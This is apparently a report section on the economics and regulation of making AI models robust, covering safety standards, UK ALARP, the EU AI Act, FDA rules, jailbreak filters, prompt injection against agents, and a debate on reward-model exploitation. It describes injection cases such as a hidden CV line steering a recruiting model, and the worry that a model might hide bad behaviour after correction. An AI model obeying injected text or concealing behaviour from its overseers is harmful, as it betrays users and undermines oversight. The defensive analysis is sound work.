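A bank loses money when its fraud model fails, so it has a financial incentive to make the model robust. The maker of a diagnostic model or a driverless car has a weaker financial incentive, because most of the harm from an error falls on patients or pedestrians. Safety standards and laws exist partly to make up for this. Some help a developer decide how much effort a hazard deserves, but none of those discussed here sets a general minimum accuracy on shifted or attacked inputs.

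### Who bears the cost of an error?

A developer that counts only its own losses in the break-even condition will set cₓ, the cost of an error on an exposed input, too low. For example, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, estimates in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* (updated November 2026) that a fatal injury at work costs society £2,264,000. Victims and their families bear £2,012,000 of this, mostly a money value for the lost life. The government bears £140,900 and the employer £111,200, or about 5%. The employer bears a larger share, 17%, when an injury keeps someone off work for at least a week.

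If a developer bore only 5% of the cost of a fatal error and its other costs stayed the same, exposed inputs would have to be about 20 times as common for robustness to pay off for the developer. Courts can increase the developer's share by making it compensate victims, but many victims never sue. A patient may not learn that a model missed the disease, and a rejected loan applicant may not learn that a model made the decision. A small company also can't pay more than it has, so if it owns £5 million and causes £50 million of harm, other people bear the remaining £45 million.

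Outsiders suffer more when many organisations use the same model. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model, one in ten is rejected by all five, and applying to another of these lenders doesn't help. Epic's sepsis model ran in hundreds of hospitals, so a weakness in it could affect patients in all of them at once.

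Counting the effects on everyone doesn't always favour robustness, because a robust model's lower accuracy on familiar inputs also harms people other than its developer. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's scans come from an unfamiliar scanner. A robust model's error rate is 4 percentage points lower on those scans but 0.3 points higher on the rest. In 100,000 scans, it prevents 200 errors and adds 285. If errors are equally harmful in both groups of scans, the robust model is worse for patients, whoever pays for its development.

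### Can a safety requirement cost lives?

Strict requirements can also do harm by delaying a system that would save lives. Suppose a driverless taxi service would prevent 50 deaths a year, and two more years of work on robustness would raise this to 55. If the company waits, 100 people die whom the first version would have saved, and the better version takes 20 years to offset those deaths.

A developer's accounts can leave out these benefits as well as the harms. For example, the fee a hospital pays for a screening model may be far less than the value of the sight or lives the model saves. A regulator that looks only at the model's errors could therefore keep a useful product off the market.

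The argument for launching early is weaker if the company estimated the 50 deaths from tests in good weather, since the estimate is most likely to be wrong in conditions that differ from the tests. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the first version unimproved. The company could launch in a few places where it has good evidence, continue its work on robustness, and expand later. The people at risk also may not be the ones who benefit. A pedestrian who never takes a taxi has not agreed to a higher risk in exchange for safer trips for passengers.

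Safety requirements should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do and how much it would cost to prevent. Carmakers have a method for assessing the harm, and British safety law has a test that considers both harm and cost.

### Grading a car's hazards

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers who follow it list the ways in which a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each hazard on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes:

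- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, an incredible situation, to E4, a highly probable one.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

Exposure here means how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, such as driving at motorway speed. It differs from p, the share of inputs that are shifted or attacked.

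The three ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* is equivalent to adding the three ratings when none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. If any rating is zero, the hazard falls outside the standard's safety process.

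Suppose a fault could make a car swerve into the next lane at motorway speed. Someone could die (S3), the car often travels at that speed (E4), and the driver would have almost no time to correct it (C3). The total is 10, so the grade is D. Now suppose a fault in a parking assistant could make the car bump into someone at walking pace. The injuries would be light (S1), the car parks on most trips (E4), and most drivers would brake in time (C2). The total is 7, so the grade is A.

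According to Electronic Design, controllability refers to what the driver can do, not what the car's electronics can do. If nobody is in the car to brake, the parking hazard presumably becomes C3 and its grade rises to B. Removing the driver can therefore raise the required effort even when the software and the possible injuries stay the same.

A higher grade means stricter methods for designing, testing and reviewing the system. For hardware, ISO 26262 also suggests a maximum rate of dangerous random failures, which for grade D is one per 100 million hours. The standard has no comparable figure for how often a vision model may miss a pedestrian.

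A developer can assign the grades without knowing p, which solves one difficulty with the break-even condition. Records of ordinary driving show how often a car travels at motorway speed, even if nobody knows how often its model will fail there. The developer can then concentrate robust training on mistakes that could cause a grade D hazard. But the ratings involve judgement, and changing one of them by a single class changes the grade. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives example results to make ratings more consistent, but only for collisions caused by systems that control the car's motion.

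### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. But a vision model can miss a pedestrian in fog without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such hazards, which arise because the system's specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation. The hazard behind Waymo's flood recall probably falls under ISO 21448, because the car detected the water and kept going.

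Developers using ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. If developers know that the car performs badly in low sun, they can train the model on more images taken in low sun, add another sensor or stop the car from driving in those conditions. They also have to look for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied places and simulating unusual combinations of events. They continue until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have chosen and justified.

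The choice of criterion greatly affects how a company can test its cars. Suppose a company accepts one dangerous misjudgement per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3, it would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take just over a year. If the company retrained its model every month, it would never finish testing any version. It would therefore have to rely partly on simulations and tests of difficult scenarios, and check that these predict what happens on the road.

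ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published sooner than a full ISO standard. Developers who follow it turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data. For instance, if the car must stop for pedestrians at night, the training and test data need enough examples of them, including some in dark clothing or partly hidden. Developers also have to plan how to monitor the model after release and present a structured argument, based on their evidence, that the car is safe enough.

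Together, the three standards make it hard to justify a model by its average accuracy alone. But two carmakers could follow all of them and accept different rates of missed pedestrians, because each chooses its own criterion. ISO 21448 mentions several principles for choosing one, such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Another is the rule that British courts apply to workplace risks.

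### Britain's test of gross disproportion

Employers in Britain must keep risks to workers and the public as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The usual definition comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The court compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

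HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a ratio. A measure is not reasonably practicable if

cost ÷ value of the harm prevented > disproportion factor

A safety measure can be rejected if its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by some factor. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, that factor is 1. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, it is higher and rises with the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for the factor, and no court has given authoritative guidance on setting it. HSE does describe rules of thumb from nuclear safety: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

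Suppose a warehouse company runs driverless forklift trucks whose standard detector sometimes misses people in dim or dusty aisles. A robust detector would prevent one death every 50 years and one serious injury every two years, and it would cost £150,000 a year. At HSE's current values, preventing the deaths is worth £2,264,000 ÷ 50, or £45,280 a year. Preventing the injuries, if each would have kept someone off work for at least a week, is worth £45,600 ÷ 2, or £22,800 a year. The total is £68,080 a year.

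The robust detector fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs 2.2 times as much as the harm it prevents. But 2.2 is below the factor of 3 for workers, so the company should buy it. The most that the company would spend depends on the test:

| Test | Most to spend per year |
|---|---|
| The company's own accident costs | £6,100 |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test, counting all of society's costs | £68,100 |
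| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 3 | £204,200 |

If the company paid all ten years' costs (£1.5 million) at the start, it would have to discount the later benefits. At HSE's rate of 1.5% a year, the ratio would rise to about 2.4, still below 3.

A ratio slightly above 3 isn't enough on its own to justify refusing the detector. HSE warns that inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and it won't be convinced by a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, unless the analyst has already used cautious values. In this example, the company could confidently refuse the detector only if it cost more than about £613,000 a year.

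A cheaper measure might change the result. If better lighting cost £20,000 a year and prevented 80% of these accidents, it would easily pass the ordinary test. With the lighting installed, the robust detector would prevent only £13,600 of harm a year, so its ratio of cost to benefit would be 11 and the company could reasonably leave it out. The company should also subtract any harm caused by the detector's accuracy penalty from the harm it prevents before applying the factor. If the detector caused more accidents in bright aisles than it prevented in dim ones, it would have no net safety benefit and would not be required, whatever the factor.

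The rule doesn't demand unlimited spending on rare disasters, as an example in HSE's checklist shows. A chemical plant will run for 25 years, with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283, so even with a factor of 10 it might be reasonable to spend only about £93,000. The example uses money values from 2003, when HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800. A developer who used that figure today would understate the benefit by about 40%.

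Economists have struggled to reconcile the rule with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a conflict that the paper *ALARP* set out to resolve. If the company spent its £150,000 on measures that only just passed the ordinary test, it would prevent more than twice as much harm. One reason to accept the waste is that estimates for rare accidents are unreliable, and the company that makes them saves money if they are too low. Another is that the company profits from the risk while its workers bear most of the harm.

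Of the approaches discussed here, the ALARP rule comes closest to setting how much a developer should spend on robustness. But applying it requires an estimate of the accidents that a robust model would prevent, which depends on p. The rule also covers only risks to health and safety, not harms such as being wrongly refused a loan. Nor can a developer use the calculation to justify falling short of good practice. If robust training became the accepted way to build people detectors for warehouses, a company would have to adopt it or show unequivocally that an alternative was at least as effective.

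### The EU's "appropriate" level of robustness

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education, lending and medicine. The Act classes models that judge whether people are creditworthy as high-risk, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud, such as a bank's card-fraud model.

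The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

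Article 15 of the Act allows a provider to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, so the model itself doesn't necessarily have to be robust. A medical system could therefore meet part of the requirement by refusing unreadable images and referring the patient to a specialist. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system. A hospital can look up these levels for two products, but they may not be comparable, because the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure robustness.

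The phrases "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" set different standards. A company could argue that an expensive improvement isn't appropriate to the risk, but the second phrase seems to require any improvement that is possible. In the *Edwards* case, the British court said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Article 15 has no equivalent of the gross disproportion test for deciding how much cost matters.

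The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that the Act, read literally, sets an "impossibly high bar", because no known method makes AI systems fully resistant to attack. This criticism is fair, since even the best defended image classifier on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of attacked photographs. But Article 15 requires technical solutions for cybersecurity to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a court would probably not require a provider to defeat every attack. It could, however, reject a product with no defence against an easy one.

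None of this binds providers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and lending. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements for some of these products where existing law protects people equally well.

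Article 15 won't apply directly to cars, aircraft or machinery. EU officials will instead write similar requirements into the separate laws for those products. The rules for machinery, which would include the warehouse's forklift trucks, must apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider only has to sell one unit before the deadline to keep selling the same model afterwards. The exemption could discourage the improvements the Act is meant to bring about, because redesigning an old system to make it more robust might count as a significant change and subject the system to every requirement for high-risk AI.

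### The missing robustness standard

European standards were supposed to give providers more detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write specifications for robustness and several other subjects. If the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

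*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that a standard on quality management had appeared by July 2026 but others were still in development. The robustness standard is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the standard's starting date as 4 August 2026.

A related cybersecurity standard, which covers inputs designed to fool a model, suggests how long the work might take. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its start as 5 November 2024, and the draft went out for public comment 18 months later, on 7 May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*). At that pace, the robustness draft would go out for comment in February 2028, two months after Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment and lending.

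CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that may speed up publication by letting the standards bodies skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so companies might have to work with a first edition with known faults.

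Even a finished standard may not contain the number developers want. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the planned standards are too general because they apply to every kind of AI. They think "robust" means little until a provider specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes. Protection from attacks may be crucial for a driverless car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose general standards for shared terms, more specific ones for each field, and a collection of tests that providers can keep up to date.

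Their proposal would help a developer choose the right tests, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) leaves this to the company, which has to work out which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

For now, a provider can set its own threshold and record the reasons. A recruitment company might allow its model's error rate to be at most 2 percentage points higher on foreign qualifications than on domestic ones, and have a person review applications from countries where the gap is larger. It could defend that limit by estimating how many suitable applicants the model would reject and what it would cost to reject fewer. A regulator could then examine the limit and the reasoning behind it, though it might still disagree.

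### Changing and monitoring medical AI in the United States

Rules on updates can also affect whether robustness is worthwhile. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. If a model needed retraining every few months, applying for authorisation each time could make retraining too slow and expensive, and a robust model that lasted longer without retraining would be more attractive.

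Manufacturers can now get the FDA to authorise updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The plan's main contents are the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change it covers (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

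For example, the maker of a model that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it once a year on images from newly introduced scanners. The maker could commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 92% of bleeds on each type of scanner and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Otherwise, hospitals would keep the old version. The maker could not use this plan to make the model detect tumours as well, because that would be a different medical use.

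A plan like this turns robustness to new scanners into a measurable target that the FDA has reviewed. The manufacturer still needs enough data to test it. With 100 confirmed bleeds per scanner type, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so a version with a true detection rate of 87% could easily pass. With 1,000, the margin would be less than 2 points. Rare diseases and uncommon scanners make samples that large hard to collect, which is one reason to train on varied data from the start.

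The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If a new disease unexpectedly changed how the scans look, the manufacturer might have to apply again before releasing a suitable update. It should therefore arrange a fallback for the interim in advance, such as having hospitals stop using the model for affected patients or have a specialist check its results.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. This system works best for sudden, obvious failures. If a model's detection rate fell from 92% to 85%, doctors might notice each missed bleed only later and blame the difficulty of the case rather than the model. The manufacturer would learn of the decline sooner by regularly comparing a random sample of results with specialists' diagnoses. The FDA can require extra monitoring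 for particular devices, but software that only supports a clinician's judgement can fall outside its device rules.

The FDA's rules also set no general minimum for robustness. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. If the older product was tested only on scans from a few large hospitals, matching its results is weak evidence of how the new one will perform in a small clinic. To find out, the manufacturer has to include such clinics in its own tests.

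## Does robustness pay for general-purpose models and AI agents?

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, does thousands of jobs for people its developer never meets, whereas a fraud model does one job for one bank. Other companies, called deployers, pay to build the language model into tutoring software, customer service and programming tools. The developer decides how robust the model is, but deployers, their customers and outsiders bear most of the harm when it fails.

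### One development cost, many break-even points

The break-even condition still applies, but it now has to include the savings and losses of every deployer. If deployer i makes Nᵢ requests a year, robustness pays for itself within a year if

sum over all deployers of Nᵢ × [pᵢ·cₓᵢ·(s₀ − s₁) − (1 − pᵢ)·cₙᵢ·z] > D

The share of attacks and the costs of errors differ between deployers, but the development cost D appears only once.

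Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers, each making 10 million requests a year, and could build a robust version of its model for $10 million. Only 30 of the deployers face attacks, which make up one in 10,000 of their requests. Each successful attack costs the deployer $1,000, and the robust version lowers the attackers' success rate by 50 percentage points. Each of the 30 would save $500,000 a year, so none would pay the $10 million alone, but together they would save $15 million a year, more than the robust version costs to build.

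But all 1,000 deployers would bear the accuracy penalty. If the robust version wrongly refuses an extra 0.1% of ordinary requests, it adds 10 million refusals a year. Robustness still pays if each one costs 10 cents, or $1 million in total, but not if each costs $1, or $10 million in total. In the second case, the developer could offer the robust version as an option. If only the 30 exposed deployers used it, wrong refusals would cost $300,000, and the developer and deployers together would be $4.7 million better off.

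When a failure would harm people other than the deployer, the developer has to build in robustness for every deployer instead of making it optional. A deployer whose chatbot helps someone build a weapon may lose nothing itself, so it has little reason to choose a version that refuses more requests.

Attackers can spread their costs in the same way. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $500 per deployer isn't worth developing against one company, but it could earn $500,000 if it works against all 1,000. The attacker can also practise on whichever product is cheapest and has the least user monitoring. But the developer can see attacks on many deployers and fix a weakness for all of them with one update.

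### Which robustness comes with size?

Larger models tend to handle natural variety better, mainly because developers train them on more of it. A model trained on text in many languages, formats and subjects will receive fewer unfamiliar inputs. This fits the earlier results for photographs and census records. Making a model larger doesn't give it information about a law that changed after its training, but a deployer can often include the new law in the request.

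Resistance to attack has been harder to achieve. FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, studied whether larger models resist attacks better in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), partly because attackers might get assistants with access to email and shared files to reveal confidential data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which gave fuller results, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computing power. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, and they gained more from the extra power than defenders did. The trends suggested that very large, adversarially trained models might eventually favour the defender, but the experiments used open models much smaller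 than the leading commercial ones.

Commercial models have needed added protection too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested one of Anthropic's models on attacks meant to get forbidden information about chemical weapons. With only its ordinary safety training, the model refused 14% of them.

### Filters against dangerous misuse

A jailbreak is an attack in which someone words requests so that a model gives help it has been trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a field. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a chemical or biological weapon.

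Sharma and colleagues didn't try to make the model itself robust. They put filters around it, which they built in three steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. They had a language model write example conversations of both kinds, then varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks.
3. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

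They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but it depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of the attacks that had often got past the unguarded model. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real users' requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

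*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's next version. Attackers had got past the first design by disguising requests and answers so that each looked harmless on its own. The new system judges each answer together with the request. It first scores every conversation with a "probe", a simple formula that needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already calculated. About 5.5% of conversations then go to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

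The table compares this system with earlier designs. A serious weakness means a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing (first design = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
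| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest design uses much less computing than the first. If the first still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the newest would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the first design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop from 0.38% probably comes from changes in the classifiers' training, their thresholds or the traffic. The newest system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

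The tests also don't clearly show that the newest system is the hardest to break. If it had the same rate of weaknesses as the two-classifier design, 198,000 attempts would have found no more than one weakness about 48% of the time. Even at the first design's rate, this would have happened about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions and rewards. No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design that gave nearly full detail on every question, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

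Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate, which is a drawback for the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked normally. When it had to use the disguises that two attacks required, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. These errors would be a serious problem for a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that people may find others that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

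Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends mostly on the value of preventing a disaster. Suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day and its filter refuses 0.05% of them, or half a million. If half of those refusals are mistakes and each costs a user $1, the mistakes cost about $91 million a year. Ignoring the costs of computing and development, the filter would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than about 0.09 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the developer has to rely on judgement about the threat, as with the rare disasters discussed earlier.

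The average also doesn't show how wrong refusals vary between customers. The probe flagged legitimate scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a drug company could face far more wrong refusals than a travel agent. A developer could reduce these refusals by verifying scientific customers' identities and giving them a less restrictive filter.

### When a weak filter delays a product

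Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei described the delays as costly. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers some of the company's most advanced models and will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also attributes the delays to inadequate safeguards.

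If a company holds back models until they are adequately protected, a better filter also brings in revenue sooner. If a model would earn $50 million a week, a $20 million project that allowed its release four weeks earlier would be worth $200 million to the company, even if nobody tried to misuse the model. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to invest in robustness, although most of the potential victims are outsiders. This incentive lasts only while company policy or the law requires inadequately protected models to wait, because otherwise lowering the standard would be the cheapest way to earn the $200 million.

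### Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email, buying things or changing files. Many agents read text written by strangers. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to recommend an interview. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by FAR AI's co-founder, gives the example of a web page that could make ChatGPT pass on a password.

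In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In an SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types a database command into a form that should contain only data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by telling the database which part is the command and which is the data. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from its user or a stranger. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

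Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions, marking outside text as data, or adding a detector for suspicious text. But it is hard to know how well these defences will work against an attacker who has studied them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

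The alternative is to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C recommends reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If a company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, an agent shouldn't have access to that system while reading a stranger's email.

Suppose a company's email assistant can make payments and is attacked ten times a year. If 20% of attacks succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A hardened model that lowered the success rate to 1% would reduce this to $5,000. Alternatively, the company could keep the original model but have an employee make all payments, at a cost of $3,000 a year in staff time. If a successful attack could then do only $500 of damage, the expected annual cost, including staff time, would be $4,000.

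The two measures look about equally good until attackers try more often. With 100 attacks a year, the company would lose $50,000 with the hardened model but only $13,000, including staff time, with the restricted one. Using both would reduce the total to $3,500. A limit on payments applies however the attacker words the message, while hardening lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. The value of hardening therefore depends on the number of attempts and on an error rate that a new attack can raise.

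Limits on what agents can do make them less useful. David C describes a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), of Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major attempts to prevent prompt injection through the structure of the system. One model sees only the user's request and plans the work. A second model reads untrusted text but can't take actions. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break security rules. On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, this design completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

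That is a penalty of 7 percentage points, which may be acceptable for an agent, though it would be ruinous for a bank's fraud model. If a failed task costs the user $1, the design costs an average of 7 cents per task. If a successful attack costs $1,000 and an undefended agent falls for a third of attacks, a design that stopped every attack would pay for itself once more than about one task in 4,800 involved an attack. An agent that sorts a company's own documents may never face an attack, while one that reads email from the public could easily exceed that rate.

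The NCSC has consistently advised limiting what AI agents can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises guidance that draws on work with the agency's counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Under this guidance, organisations should give agents the least access they need, for the shortest possible time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent isn't ready for deployment if they can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August 2026 the agency again urged organisations to supervise agents, control their access tightly and run them in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what software can reach.

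Developers have accepted much of this diagnosis but continue to harden their models. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote about the agent in its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. It makes economic sense for the developer to harden the model once for everyone and for each deployer to limit what its agent can do, because only the deployer knows whether the agent needs to make payments and how much a bad one would cost.

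Limits help least when the dangerous action is the agent's whole purpose, such as paying invoices from strangers. The company could cap each payment, allow payments only to known suppliers, or have a person approve anything unusual. It should also record failed actions, since David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

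### Does AI alignment depend on robustness?

AI safety researchers have also disagreed about how much of their own effort should go into robustness. Gleave and McLean of FAR AI made the case for concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), arguing that models stay vulnerable even as they become very capable. Their main example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They cite an experiment in which an opponent trained with less than 14% as much computing beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting a weakness. A later version of the opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move.

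This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because many methods use one model to train another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the main model to get higher predicted ratings. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training tends to push the main model towards it, much like an unintended attack on the reward model.

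Gleave and McLean estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transformed the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Their definition of "solved" required only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Because a large field had already worked on robustness for years with modest results, they did not recommend that safety researchers concentrate on it. They were more enthusiastic about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable models.

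Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that training on human feedback already tolerates errors in the reward model. Developers keep collecting ratings during training, so when the main model starts to exploit an error, people rate some of the resulting bad answers, and the new ratings correct the error. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the answers the main model is currently giving, not about every possible answer. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that developers need more ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer. Any remaining errors would make the product somewhat worse but wouldn't be dangerous.

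Gleave accepted part of this but thought the number of ratings could become impractical. Suppose a reward model has 100 kinds of error and each rating costs $5. If one correction fixes a whole kind of error, fixing them all costs $500. If each kind has 1,000 variants that people must correct separately, fixing them all costs $500,000, and training may expose new variants faster than people can rate them. Gleave expected this to become a bigger problem once developers trained models to outperform people, because that would take much more training than copying human skills. Gleave also worried that a model rewarded even briefly for bad behaviour could respond to later corrections by hiding the behaviour instead of stopping it.

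Greenblatt's argument is strongest when a single error does little harm and people can recognise it afterwards. For example, if a chatbot learns to flatter its users, its developer can collect new ratings and train it again. The argument is much weaker if a single action can cause irreversible harm or if people can't tell that an answer is bad. Greenblatt limited the claim to cases where individual errors do little harm, and agreed that adversarial training could help prevent high-stakes failures.

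Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn from fewer examples in adversarial training, which Greenblatt's argument depends on, but that attackers gained more than defenders from extra compute. Gleave and McLean's forecast looks reasonable so far, because AI now surpasses people in one field after another, as Amodei writes, while jailbreaks and prompt injection still have no complete solution.

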